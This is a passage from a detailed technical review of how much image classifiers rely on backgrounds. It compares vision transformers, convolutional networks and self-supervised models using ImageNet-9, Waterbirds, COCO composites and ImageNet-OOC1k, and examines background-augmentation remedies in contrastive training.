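| Supervised → partly labelled training data | 13 | 80% → 82% | 8 → 7 | unmarked |
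| Standard → B-cos (a design for easier interpretation) | 12 | 77% → 75% | 7 → 10 | below 0.05 |
| Standard → vision-language, zero-shot | 24 | 81% → 74% | 7 → 7 | unmarked |
| Convolutional → transformer | 46 | 81% → 81% | 8 → 7 | below 0.05 |

In each of the first six comparisons, the more accurate group has the smaller gap. The ceiling would produce this pattern, but it probably does not explain all of it. A small fixed shift in log-odds changes accuracy in proportion to p(1−p), where p is accuracy, so its effect is about a fifth larger at 75% accuracy than at 81%. If accuracy on the composites follows ImageNet accuracy, this would widen the gap of the linear-probe models from 7 points to between 8 and 9, but the measured gap was 12.

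The linear-probe result is also surprising because other researchers had found that self-supervised transformers attend closely to objects. Hesse and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that attention maps may not reliably explain a transformer's answers. After fine-tuning, however, the self-supervised models had smaller gaps than their supervised counterparts. Many of the self-supervised models had also been trained on more images, so the training method is not the only difference.

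The comparisons of architectures and of vision-language models with supervised ones are better evidence of how much weight models give the background, because greater accuracy cannot explain their results. Transformers were as accurate as convolutional networks on average and had a gap one point smaller. Because the figures are rounded, the true difference could be anything from almost zero to almost two points, and Hesse and colleagues warn that they had less control over other differences in this comparison. The vision-language models were seven points less accurate on ImageNet than the supervised models but had the same gap. Given the ceiling, we would expect their gap to be larger, so they may give the background less weight, although they also chose their answers differently, by matching images to class names.

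The significance levels deserve some caution because several comparisons count the same supervised model more than once, as the counterpart of several other models. In the vision-language comparison, for example, ViT-B/16 fills many of the 24 places. These repeated entries are not independent, and a test that treats them as independent will tend to overstate significance.

### A harder test, far from the ceiling

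Li chose one classifier from each of 40 architecture families, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and hybrids. Their ImageNet accuracies range from 63.1% to 88.9%. The objects and backgrounds come from COCO, a set of photographs in which annotators outlined each object. For each of eight labels, Li cut out 100 objects, scaled them to the same size and pasted them in the middle of 100 backgrounds of each of eight kinds. Guessing among the eight labels would be right 12.5% of the time.

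The hardest pairing puts cars on clouds, buses on concrete walls, dogs on sky, trucks on sea, cats on grass, airplanes on buildings, horses on snow and trains on trees. Li used half of the classifiers to choose this pairing. On new photographs, the other half averaged 50.3% accuracy with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest pairing. Both versions use the same objects and pieces of scenery, so only the combinations differ.

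These averages cover 14 of the 20 classifiers in that half. Li excluded the other six because pasting the 800 objects back onto their original photographs changed the number these classifiers got right by more than eight. A classifier could still pass this check if it gained as many correct answers as it lost. With all 20 classifiers included, the drop was 6.5 points, so the exclusions made little difference.

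More accurate classifiers lost less accuracy. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the drop was −0.80 on the new photographs and −0.91 on the photographs that Li had used to choose the pairing. A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the pattern here. On the original photographs, MobileNetV3-Small, the least accurate of the 20 on ImageNet, fell from 33.1% to 23.2%, a drop of 0.49 in log-odds. The average of the 18 classifiers that passed the check on those photographs fell from 49.8% to 42.4%. If the background had the same weight in every classifier, that average would also have dropped by 0.49 in log-odds, which is about 12 percentage points instead of 7.4.

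This is the best evidence so far that more accurate ImageNet classifiers give conflicting backgrounds less weight, but it does not show that accuracy itself is the cause. Five of the 20 classifiers were trained on data beyond ImageNet-1k, and they lost 4.6 points on the new photographs, compared with 7.2 for the other 15. On a third set of photographs, the losses were 3.5 and 7.7 points. Li decided on this comparison after seeing the main results, and only five classifiers had extra training data. Still, Hesse and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they compared ImageNet-1k with ImageNet-21k. Training on the extra photographs may have led the classifiers to rely on the object, or those photographs may simply have included more of the unusual combinations of object and background.

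The result also depends heavily on airplanes and trucks. Accuracy fell by 22.9 points for airplanes on buildings and 13.9 points for trucks on the sea, which together account for about 70% of the average drop over the eight labels. After Li removed these two objects and backgrounds, accuracy across all 20 classifiers fell by only about 3 points on the hardest remaining pairing. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy may therefore largely reflect how well classifiers deal with airplanes and trucks.

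Difficult backgrounds are not always rare. Buildings appear in 37% of COCO's airplane photographs, whereas the sea appears in only 2% of its truck photographs. Having a building somewhere in a training photograph may help little, because an airplane pasted in front of a wall looks different from one parked near a terminal.

In 79 pairs of classifiers, one was clearly more accurate than the other on the new photographs, averaged over all combinations of object and background. None of these pairs clearly changed order on the hardest combination, so someone choosing between two of these classifiers would seldom be wrong to pick the one with the better average. But all 14 classifiers that passed the pasting check lost some accuracy on the new photographs, although for three of them the loss could be chance. All of Bersch and colleagues' models also lost accuracy on dissimilar backgrounds.

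## Do vision transformers rely less on backgrounds than convolutional networks?

Vision transformers do not consistently rely less on backgrounds than convolutional networks when both have had similar pretraining. Studies from 2021 and 2022 reported that they did, but most of these studies compared models that also differed in training data, size or augmentation (random changes to the training images). In a 2022 comparison of models with the same pretraining data, the newest convolutional networks had slightly smaller background gaps than the transformers, though the gaps were about equal when measured in log-odds. In a later test of 35 models, unusual backgrounds lowered the accuracy of both types.

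### From patches to one answer

ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network multiplies each patch's 768 numbers (three colour values per pixel) by a learned matrix to produce a "token", a list of numbers that describes the patch, and then adds a code for the patch's position. It also includes a 197th token, the classification token, which starts out the same for every image. All 197 tokens pass through 12 blocks. Each block contains an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a step that processes each token separately. After the last block, a linear layer computes the class scores from the classification token alone.

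In the attention step, the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token. Token i then receives a weighted average of all the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights add up to 1, and the network computes them afresh for every image.

Suppose a bird fills 20 of an image's 196 patches. An average over all positions, like the one at the end of ResNet-50, gives those patches 10% of the weight. If the classification token's query matches the bird's keys better than the background's, so that the bird patches' attention scores are higher by 3 before the softmax, each bird patch gets about 20 times the weight of a background patch, and the bird gets 70% in total. Attention could reduce background reliance in this way, although a convolutional network can do something similar by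 producing larger features where the object is.

Attention could also increase background reliance. The training loss doesn't distinguish the bird from the water, so the network may learn to give the water more weight if water predicts the label. Each patch can also take in information from the whole image starting in the first block, so the token at the bird's position may carry information about the water.

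In practice, most of the mixing seems to happen late. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) inserted the classification token only in the last of ViT-B/16's 12 blocks. ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.20% to 78.61%, so the token had collected most of the information for classification in that one block. The last block also spreads information among the patches. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the final classifier to a single patch token instead of the classification token, it was still right for 75.75% of images on average.

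In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch token most similar to the classification token lay inside the box around the object. For a vision transformer, it did in 42.7% of images. For a ResNet, where they used the average over all positions in place of the classification token, the figure was 68.4%. They call this "lazy aggregation" and describe the background patches as a shortcut. But when they covered more than half of the image, starting with the patches most similar to the classification token, the accuracy of ViT-B/16 did not fall and sometimes rose slightly. Covering the least similar patches first caused a sharp drop. If the network had depended on the content of those background patches, covering them should have lowered its accuracy. It is more likely that information about the object had spread into the tokens at background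 positions, as Shi and colleagues also propose.

A patch token can therefore resemble the final answer even if the pixels beneath it did not contribute to that answer. This weakens the common reading, described in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025), that the classification token's attention marks the patches a model relies on. According to *Thicker and Quicker* (2025), some transformers also turn a few patch tokens into extra classification tokens that no longer describe their own patch. Engineers can add spare tokens, called registers, for this purpose, but in Shi and colleagues' test registers did not bring the best-matching patch back to the object. In a smaller transformer, limiting attention to small windows in every layer raised the share of images with that patch inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 72.3%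 to 63.9%.

### The first comparisons, 2021 and 2022

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compared ViT-L/16 with BiT-M-R101x3, an enlarged ResNet from the Big Transfer (BiT) family. Both models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on the smaller ImageNet-1k. They were similar in size (305 and 388 million parameters) and published ImageNet accuracy (85.2% and 84.7%), though their training methods differed in some details. The last column below gives the paper's ImageNet-9 accuracies as log-odds.

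| Model | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap (points) | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 94.3% | 81.2% | 76.6% | 4.6 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 | 0.51 |
| ViT-L/16 | 96.7% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 6.8 | 0.54 |

The transformer relied more on the background than BiT did, as measured by the background gap, which was designed for this test. Its gap was larger than BiT's, and about twice as large in log-odds. But the transformer was more accurate on every version of the test, and Paul and Chen concluded that it copes better with changed backgrounds.

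The BiT figures are doubtful. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) found that the way images are resized and cropped strongly affects BiT models' performance. This BiT model's ImageNet accuracy was 78.2% with the standard procedure and 84.2% with the one recommended for it. With the standard procedure, its accuracies on ImageNet-9 were almost exactly those Paul and Chen had reported, so Paul and Chen had probably put BiT at the same disadvantage.

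Ghiasi and colleagues tested models on ImageNet photographs in which they had blanked out either the inside of the object's bounding box or everything outside it. They measured how often the correct class was among a model's five most probable answers, and expressed this as a share of the model's accuracy on intact images.

| Models | Object box only | Background only |
|---|---|---|
| Four vision transformers | 93.9–96.2% | 28.1–33.7% |
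| Four convolutional networks | 86.8–90.7% | 15.9–19.7% |

The transformers did better than the convolutional networks both when the object was missing and when the background was missing, so they could use the background more but needed it less. The test did not include conflicting backgrounds, so it cannot show which architecture is more easily misled by them. Ghiasi and colleagues also point out that the box around an object includes some background, which would help any model that is good at using backgrounds.

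The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of architecture, because Ghiasi and colleagues used ready-made models from public collections without matching their size, pretraining data or augmentation. ViT-L/16, for example, has about twelve times as many parameters as ResNet-50. The photographs came from the ImageNet training set, so the models had probably been trained on many of them, and a larger model may simply have memorized more.

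### Waterbirds

Waterbirds tests whether a model picks up a new spurious cue during fine-tuning. Sagawa and colleagues created it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background.

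In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned transformers and BiT models on Waterbirds. They used versions pretrained on ImageNet-1k (about 1.3 million images) and on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million by their count). The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Architecture | Parameters (millions) | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
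|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Base | 86 | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Transformer, Small | 22 | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, Tiny | 6 | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| BiT-R50x3 | 211 | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| BiT-R101x1 | 43 | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| BiT-R50x1 | 24 | 63.5% | 75.1% |

When pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the Base and Small transformers beat every BiT model, including one with more than twice as many parameters as the Base transformer. When pretrained on ImageNet-1k, all three transformers did much worse than all three BiT models. Which type of model does better therefore depends on the pretraining data and not on the architecture alone.

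The amount of data may not explain the whole reversal. The ImageNet-1k transformers are DeiT models, which have the same architecture as the others but were trained with different augmentation. Ghosal and colleagues also fine-tuned the Base transformer for 2,000 steps, the smaller transformers for 1,000 and the BiT models for 500, and used a learning rate ten times as high for the transformers. When they fine-tuned the Small transformer for longer, its accuracy on the rare combinations kept improving after average accuracy had stopped rising.

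A more direct test showed a much smaller difference. Ghosal and colleagues placed each bird on both water and land, and counted how often a model that had classified the bird correctly on one background gave the same answer on the other. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the best transformer was consistent for 93.9% of pairs and the best BiT model for 92.9%, although their worst-group accuracies differed by almost nine points.

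The transformers' advantage on Waterbirds depended on what they learned from the few counterexamples. When Ghosal and colleagues removed 90% of the waterbirds on land from the training images, BiT-R50x1 fell to roughly chance level on the worst group. The Small transformer also declined, but by less. Waterbirds therefore partly measures how well a model learns from a few dozen unusual images, which is separate from how much an ordinary ImageNet classifier uses backgrounds.

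Ghosal and colleagues attribute the robustness of the ImageNet-21k transformers to attention across the whole image. They tested this by restricting each patch to attend only to nearby patches, while the classification token could still attend to all of them. Worst-group accuracy fell steadily as they tightened the restriction. But they applied it only at test time, so some of the drop may have come from running the network differently from how it was trained.

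### Models with the same pretraining data

Pinto and colleagues objected that earlier studies had compared transformers with outdated convolutional networks, or with networks trained on less data. They compared models that were all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. These included ConvNeXt, a convolutional family that borrows design choices and training methods from transformers but has no attention, and Swin, a transformer family that limits attention to windows. The log-odds differences in the table come from these models' accuracies on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

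| Family | Type | Models | Mixed-Rand accuracy | Gap (points) | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 3 | 90.4–92.3% | 2.9–3.6 | 0.50–0.59 |
| ViT | transformer | 2 | 88.0–90.1% | 4.0–4.3 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Swin | transformer | 2 | 86.5–88.5% | 4.5 | 0.45–0.55 |
| BiT | convolutional | 6 | 75.1–80.2% | 4.5–7.0 | 0.27–0.44 |

ConvNeXt had the smallest gaps, so a small gap does not require attention. It was also the most accurate family, and its advantage disappears when the gaps are measured in log-odds. The log-odds differences for ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin overlap, each with a standard error of about 0.07 to 0.09 (treating the two image versions as independent samples). These three families therefore seem to rely on the background about equally. BiT's log-odds differences are lower, but Pinto and colleagues tested it with the standard image preparation, which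 suits it badly, so the comparison is unreliable.

Pinto and colleagues kept each family's own training recipe, because forcing all models to share one can weaken some of them. Their comparison therefore matches the pretraining data but not the augmentation or the training schedule. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) instead used a shared recipe to compare a small DeiT with a ResNet-50 of similar size and nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. It attributes the transformer's better results on unfamiliar images to its attention-like design. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) found that convolutional networks can match or beat transformers on such images after adopting some transformer design elements other than attention. Neither result is specifically about backgrounds.

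Another experiment by Pinto and colleagues shows that attention does not stop a network from using an easy cue. They joined a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph, so that either one was enough to predict the label, and fine-tuned all 13 models on these pairs. Replacing the photographs at random left accuracy at 95.7% or higher, while replacing the digits reduced it to between 48% and 53%, about the level of guessing. Both transformers and convolutional networks had learned to rely largely on the digit rather than the photograph.

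These comparisons are now history. In 2025, Hesse and colleagues found a slightly smaller gap for transformers.

### ImageNet-OOC1k

Bersch and colleagues built a test set, ImageNet-OOC1k, that varies how badly a background fits an object. It contains 1,137 ImageNet backgrounds with the original object removed (558 natural scenes, 533 human surroundings and 46 others) and 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. For their main experiment, they pasted objects onto 260 of the backgrounds to make 953,862 composites. They tested 18 transformers, including one CLIP model, and 17 convolutional networks.

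To measure the fit, they used the final layers of ten ImageNet classifiers, half of them transformers and half convolutional. That layer holds a list of weights for each class, and two classes that a network finds similar tend to have similar weights. For classes i and j with weight vectors uᵢ and uⱼ, the distance is

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ·uⱼ)/(‖uᵢ‖‖uⱼ‖).

Bersch and colleagues standardised these distances within each classifier and averaged them over all ten classifiers. For each background, they then ranked the other classes by their distance from the original object's class. For example, the closest classes to a hen are other birds, so a duck in a hen's yard is a mild mismatch, while a piece of furniture there is probably a severe one.

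In every family, accuracy falls by 9 to 19 points from the closest to the most distant classes, and the curves for convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP have similar shapes. Eight of the tested models helped define the distances, but this does not explain the drop. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points for those eight, 17.2 for six other ResNet and EfficientNet models, and 13.3 for 21 models from other families. The last group includes both convolutional networks and transformers, so these averages do not show which architecture declines more.

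Bersch and colleagues also derived distances from three self-supervised models that were not in the test. With these distances, the average drop was 12.0 points instead of 14.5, and the models' drops under the two measures correlated at 0.97. With distances based on WordNet, however, accuracy fell and then rose again. These models' accuracy seems to depend on how similar two classes look to a classifier, which may differ from how closely people would relate them.

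The models differ more clearly on backgrounds without objects, but the differences do not follow architecture. BEiT, a transformer family that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and the convolutional ConvNeXt family named the missing object most often. For some models, the correct class was among the five most probable answers for about 40% of the images. CLIP, here also a transformer, and the older convolutional networks scored lowest. Transformers may therefore have done better in Ghiasi and colleagues' background test because it compared them only with older convolutional networks. CLIP's low score does not by itself mean that it uses backgrounds less when an object is visible, because it was also much less accurate than five supervised models on Bersch and colleagues' composites.

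About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most closely related to the missing object, roughly nine times as many as chance would produce. This share ranged from 19.8% for CLIP to 28.5% for the BEiT family.

### When the patches name the object but the answer is wrong

Some errors occur even though the network has recognised the object somewhere in the image. Bersch and colleagues applied ViT-B/16's final classifier to each patch token separately, as if it were the classification token. They called an error "found but lost" if at least 20 of the 196 patches gave the object's class but the final answer was wrong. This happened in 14.1% of 75,000 composites, about a third of the model's errors. In these cases, the correct class usually ranked second in the final answer, and it was in the top five 98.7% of the time.

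The classes predicted from the patches changed from block to block. When the model clearly recognised an object, the number of patches assigned to its class grew to about 142 by the end, although the object covered only about a tenth of the picture on average. Information about the object had spread far into the background, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments, and here the spread accompanied correct predictions. In the found-but-lost cases, the number of patches stopped growing at about 54. The classification token moved towards the object's class just before the last block, then away from it in the last block.

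Bersch and colleagues then tried to recover the lost answers by swapping the model's two most probable classes when their scores were close, the classes were dissimilar, and the patches supporting the runner-up in the second-to-last block formed a tighter cluster than those supporting the winner. They used the third condition because an object is usually less spread out than scenery. The rule raised accuracy by 5.7 points. It corrected 4,277 errors in which the model had found the right answer and then lost it, along with 428 other errors, but made 456 correct answers wrong.

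That gain is probably too optimistic, because Bersch and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same composites they used to measure it. With the same thresholds, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. In the smallest, ViT-S/16, the rule turned more correct answers wrong than it recovered found-but-lost answers, and accuracy rose only because the rule also corrected other errors. One of the four averages its patches instead of using a classification token, yet 14.9% of its answers were found but lost, so the classification token is not the only possible cause.

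Failure to combine the patches' evidence also explains little of the decline in accuracy as backgrounds became less similar to the object. In most of the additional errors, hardly any patches gave the object's class. Bersch and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on convolutional networks, which may misclassify objects in the same way when they average over positions.

### Architecture or training?

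Models with the same architecture can differ considerably in how much they use the background. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) removed one patch token at a time from transformers that shared an architecture and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell. They divided the average fall for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means that an average background patch mattered more than an average object patch. The training method substantially affected this ratio. However, the test can miss cues that many patches share, such as snow, because removing one patch leaves the cue visible in the others.

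On ImageNet-9, architecture seems to change the background gap by about one point at most, and neither transformers nor convolutional networks are consistently ahead. Hesse and colleagues found a small advantage for transformers, while Pinto and colleagues found a similar advantage for ConvNeXt over ViT, which disappeared when the gap was measured in log-odds. Architecture made a larger difference on Waterbirds, but which architecture did better depended on the pretraining. The Small transformer scored 10 points higher than a BiT model of similar size after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, but 17 points lower after pretraining on ImageNet-1k. Switching from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, which also changed the augmentation, raised worst-group accuracy by 30 to 45 points for the transformers and by 12 to 20 points for BiT.

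Training therefore explains more of the known differences than architecture does, and transformers appear to gain more from extra pretraining data. The exact contributions of training and architecture are still unknown because none of these studies trained both architectures on the same images with the same augmentation and then measured how their predictions changed with the background.

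## Do self-supervised models learn the object or the scene around it?

Self-supervised models learn both the object and the scene around it. Their training rewards any feature that two views of the same photograph share, often including the background. Three kinds of self-supervised convolutional network from 2020 had background gaps of 9 to 11 points on ImageNet-9, compared with 7 for a network trained with labels. Changing the backgrounds during training reduced the gap to about 4 points for two of the three. Newer self-supervised transformers often have attention maps that outline the object, but this does not show that their answers depend on the object alone.

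### Why the training objective rewards shared backgrounds

Many self-supervised methods train a network to match two altered copies of a photograph, called views. A view is usually a random crop with its colours changed, and the program may also flip or blur it. The network converts each view into a list of numbers. Contrastive methods compare these lists using a loss called InfoNCE, which for one view is

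L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σₙ exp(sₙ/τ) ) ].

Here s⁺ is the similarity between this view (the "query") and the other view of the same photograph (the "positive"). Each sₙ is the similarity between the query and a view of a different photograph (a "negative"). Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The temperature τ is a small constant that magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive from all the candidates, so the loss falls as the positive becomes more similar to the query or the negatives become less similar.

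Suppose a photograph shows a heron on the left and open lake on the right. One random crop contains the heron and some water, and the other contains only water, so the two crops share only the lake. The table shows the loss for hypothetical networks that each encode only one part of the scene, with τ = 0.1 and 1,000 negatives.

| What the network encodes | s⁺ | Negatives | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
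| only the heron | 0 | all at 0 | 6.91 |
| only the lake | 0.8 | all at 0 | 0.29 |
| only the lake | 0.8 | 50 similar lakes at 0.8, the rest at 0 | 3.94 |

The network that encodes only the heron has to guess, because the second crop has no heron in it. The network that encodes the lake does much better, even when 50 of the negatives show similar lakes. When both crops contain the heron, encoding it also lowers the loss, so training favours a network that encodes both the heron and the lake. The two crops can also contain different objects. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, give the example of a giraffe in one crop and a zebra in the other, which teaches the network to represent the two animals alike.

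Training with labels partly corrects for reliance on backgrounds, because the label "heron" applies to herons on many backgrounds. In contrastive training, each photograph is in effect its own class, and its background never changes. *Distilling Localization for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) suggests that labels teach networks to locate objects because grass, sky and water occur in many classes, while the object is distinctive of one.

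Random cropping may remove some background reliance as well as create some. In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) replaced the random crops with a fixed central crop when training MoCo-v2, a contrastive method. Its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.7% to 26.8%. Two central crops share the whole background, and when the researchers kept the central crop but changed the backgrounds, accuracy rose to 49.6%.

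The argument also applies to methods without negatives. BYOL trains a network to predict the other view's representation, and SwAV trains it to predict the other view's cluster. Both reward the network for encoding whatever the two views have in common.

### How much self-supervised networks relied on backgrounds

Zhao and colleagues examined mistakes made by three contrastive models, including the first version of MoCo. For each misclassified photograph, they found the photographs that the model represented as most similar, and they used gradients to mark the pixels that most affected the class scores. In many of the mistakes, the similar photographs shared the background but not the object, and the marked pixels were spread across the scenery. For a network trained with labels, the marked pixels were mostly on the object. These are examples without a count, so they do not show how common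 the problem was.

Ryali and colleagues measured background reliance on ImageNet-9. They compared a supervised ResNet-50 with three self-supervised ones, each trained for 800 to 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images) and then given a linear probe. The last column below converts their accuracies to log-odds.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Object on black | Background alone | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap (points) | Log-odds difference |
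|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.4% | 86.8% | 16.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 | 0.51 |
| MoCo-v2 | 71.0% | 79.7% | 14.7% | 84.9% | 74.9% | 10.0 | 0.63 |
| BYOL | 73.8% | 81.4% | 16.5% | 86.7% | 77.6% | 9.1 | 0.63 |
| SwAV | 74.9% | 81.9% | 19.2% | 84.3% | 72.9% | 11.4 | 0.69 |

Random backgrounds misled the self-supervised networks more often than the supervised network. Greater knowledge of backgrounds does not fully explain this, because only SwAV was clearly better than the supervised network at naming the class from the background alone. The self-supervised networks were also worse at recognising objects on a plain black background.

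The differences in log-odds are fairly small, each with a standard error of about 0.06. A single comparison with the supervised network could therefore be chance, although all three differences are in the same direction. BYOL is the easiest to compare because it matches the supervised network on Mixed-Same. Its gap was larger than the supervised network's after 1,000 epochs but slightly smaller, at 6.6 points, after 300. Hesse and colleagues later found larger gaps for self-supervised models with a linear probe, but not after fine-tuning.

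With longer training, the gap grew for BYOL and SwAV and shrank only slightly for MoCo-v2, from 11.1 to 10.0 points. Ryali and colleagues suggest that MoCo-v2 differs because it compares each query with 65,536 negatives, some of which will have a similar background. This could help because encoding the lake is no longer enough to find the positive when many negatives also show a lake, as in the third row of the heron table.

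### Changing the background during training

If the shared background is the problem, an obvious remedy is to give the two views different backgrounds. This requires a mask that separates the object from the background. Older programs make masks using rules, such as treating pixels at the edge of a picture as probably background. Other programs are neural networks trained on hand-drawn masks. Ryali and colleagues avoided human annotation by starting from rule-based masks and refining them with a network pretrained without labels.

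Zhao and colleagues cut out the object and pasted it onto a new background before making the views. With rule-based masks, this raised MoCo's ImageNet accuracy from 60.6% to as much as 62.8%. Masks from a network trained on about 10,000 annotated images raised it to 65.0%. Plain grey backgrounds worked about as well as real scenery, while texture images brought no gain. The stronger MoCo-v2 gained only 0.4 points with the rule-based masks and 1.7 with the network's masks.

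Pasting also has to be limited to some of the images. Accuracy was highest when Zhao and colleagues used pasting on 30% of the images, and it fell to 47.6% when they used it on all of them, 13 points lower than with no pasting. A network trained only on pasted objects is not exposed to ordinary photographs until it is tested.

Ryali and colleagues compared three ways of changing the background, each applied to roughly 10% to 30% of views:

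- Grey: a uniform grey replaces the background.
- Random: scenery from another photograph replaces the background.
- Swapped: the query and the positive get random backgrounds, and one of the negatives shows the query's background with something else in the object's place.

Grey and random backgrounds make the scenery less useful for matching views, while swapped backgrounds penalize a network for relying on it. Suppose the positive shows the heron in a forest, and one of the 1,000 negatives shows the query's lake without the heron. A network that encodes only the lake gives the positive a similarity of 0 and that negative 0.8, so its loss is 8.29, which is worse than guessing. A network that encodes only the heron has a loss of 0.29. Background swapping needs negatives, so it works for MoCo-v2 but not for BYOL or SwAV.

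| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap before → after (points) | Log-odds difference before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2, grey | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% | 10.0 → 6.8 | 0.63 → 0.47 |
| MoCo-v2, swapped | 72.2% | 89.7% | 85.3% | 10.0 → 4.4 | 0.63 → 0.41 |
| BYOL, grey | 74.6% | 89.2% | 83.9% | 9.1 → 5.3 | 0.63 → 0.46 |
| BYOL, random | 74.8% | 90.2% | 85.8% | 9.1 → 4.4 | 0.63 → 0.42 |
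| SwAV, grey | 76.1% | 86.0% | 76.7% | 11.4 → 9.3 | 0.69 → 0.62 |
| SwAV, random | 76.1% | 85.5% | 76.5% | 11.4 → 9.0 | 0.69 → 0.59 |

The ceiling on accuracy explains only part of the decline. If MoCo-v2 had relied on the background as much as before, its gap after training with swapped backgrounds would have been about 7.5 points, but it was 4.4. The log-odds difference fell by about a third for both MoCo-v2 and BYOL, to slightly below that of the supervised network. SwAV's fell by much less, and that decline could be due to chance. ImageNet accuracy rose by about one point in each case.

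In a separate experiment with MoCo-v2, Ryali and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy from 67.7% to 68.3% by using random backgrounds in the query alone. Using them in both views raised it to 69.1%, and adding negatives with matching backgrounds raised it to 69.7%. Grey backgrounds gave 67.8% when used in the query alone and 69.3% when used throughout. Grey therefore seems to help mainly because many negatives then have the same grey background as the query, so the model can't rely on the background to tell them from the positive.

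The same background changes left the ImageNet accuracy of supervised networks almost unchanged and did not help RotNet, which learns by predicting how far a picture has been rotated. Ryali and colleagues conclude that changing backgrounds helps most when training compares images with each other. However, they judged these two cases by ordinary accuracy, and background reliance can fall without a gain in accuracy. Xiao and colleagues had found that random backgrounds in supervised training greatly reduced the background gap while lowering accuracy on unedited photographs.

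### Masks from the network itself

Mo and colleagues obtained their masks from the contrastive network using a method called ContraCAM. It calculates which positions in the network's last feature map most distinguish a photograph from others in the same batch. It then covers those positions and repeats the calculation to find other objects or the rest of the same one.

The first fix was to draw a box around one object and take both crops from inside it, so that a crop of a giraffe is no longer paired with a crop of a zebra. This helped when the training photographs showed several objects. For MoCo-v2 trained on COCO photographs, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, from 77.6% to 84.1%. Hand-drawn boxes did not always work better than estimated ones, apparently because the hand-drawn boxes include small objects that are hard to tell apart.

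The second was to blend a new background into the picture. If m is the mask, with values between 0 and 1, x₁ the photograph and b₂ scenery from another photograph, the new picture is

x = m · x₁ + (1 − m) · b₂,

calculated pixel by pixel. Where the mask is uncertain, the result is a mixture of the two pictures, which worked better than cutting along a sharp but possibly wrong outline.

Mo and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-9 with small ResNet-18 networks, trained only on photographs from the nine classes. They also tried pasting with accurate masks.

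| Training | Ordinary backgrounds: gap (log-odds) | Blended, estimated masks | Pasted, accurate masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 20.6 points (1.03) | 17.2 points (0.96) | 12.5 points (0.75) |
| BYOL | 21.3 points (1.02) | 17.5 points (0.90) | 14.4 points (0.86) |

With estimated masks, the log-odds difference hardly changed for MoCo-v2, so the gap shrank mostly because the model recognized objects better. Accurate masks had a clearer effect. The figures for ordinary backgrounds match those of Xiao and colleagues' supervised nine-class networks, which ranged from 1.00 to 1.06. Those networks had different designs and more training images, but there is no sign here that learning without labels increased reliance on backgrounds.

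Tomasev, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets*, used grey backgrounds for some views of the training photographs in a method called ReLICv2. An extra term in its loss penalises the network when two views of a photograph differ in how similar they are to other photographs. Since some views have no background, the penalty discourages the network from using it. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 77.1% on ImageNet with a linear probe, compared with 76.5% for a supervised one. Masking the background contributed little to this result. On its own it raised accuracy from 74.8% to 75.3%, while using more crops of different sizes added about 2 points. Tomasev and colleagues did not measure the background gap. On ObjectNet, which varies the background along with rotation and viewpoint, ReLICv2 scored 25.9%, compared with 23.8% for its predecessor and 26.6%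 for the supervised network.

### Wrong masks and other costs

If a mask leaves scenery attached to the object, both views share that scenery, and training still rewards the network for using it. Mo and colleagues found that their masks for bird photographs often included the branch as well as the bird, so replacing the background, however often, would not teach the network to ignore branches. If a mask cuts away part of the object, the views share less of what the network should learn.

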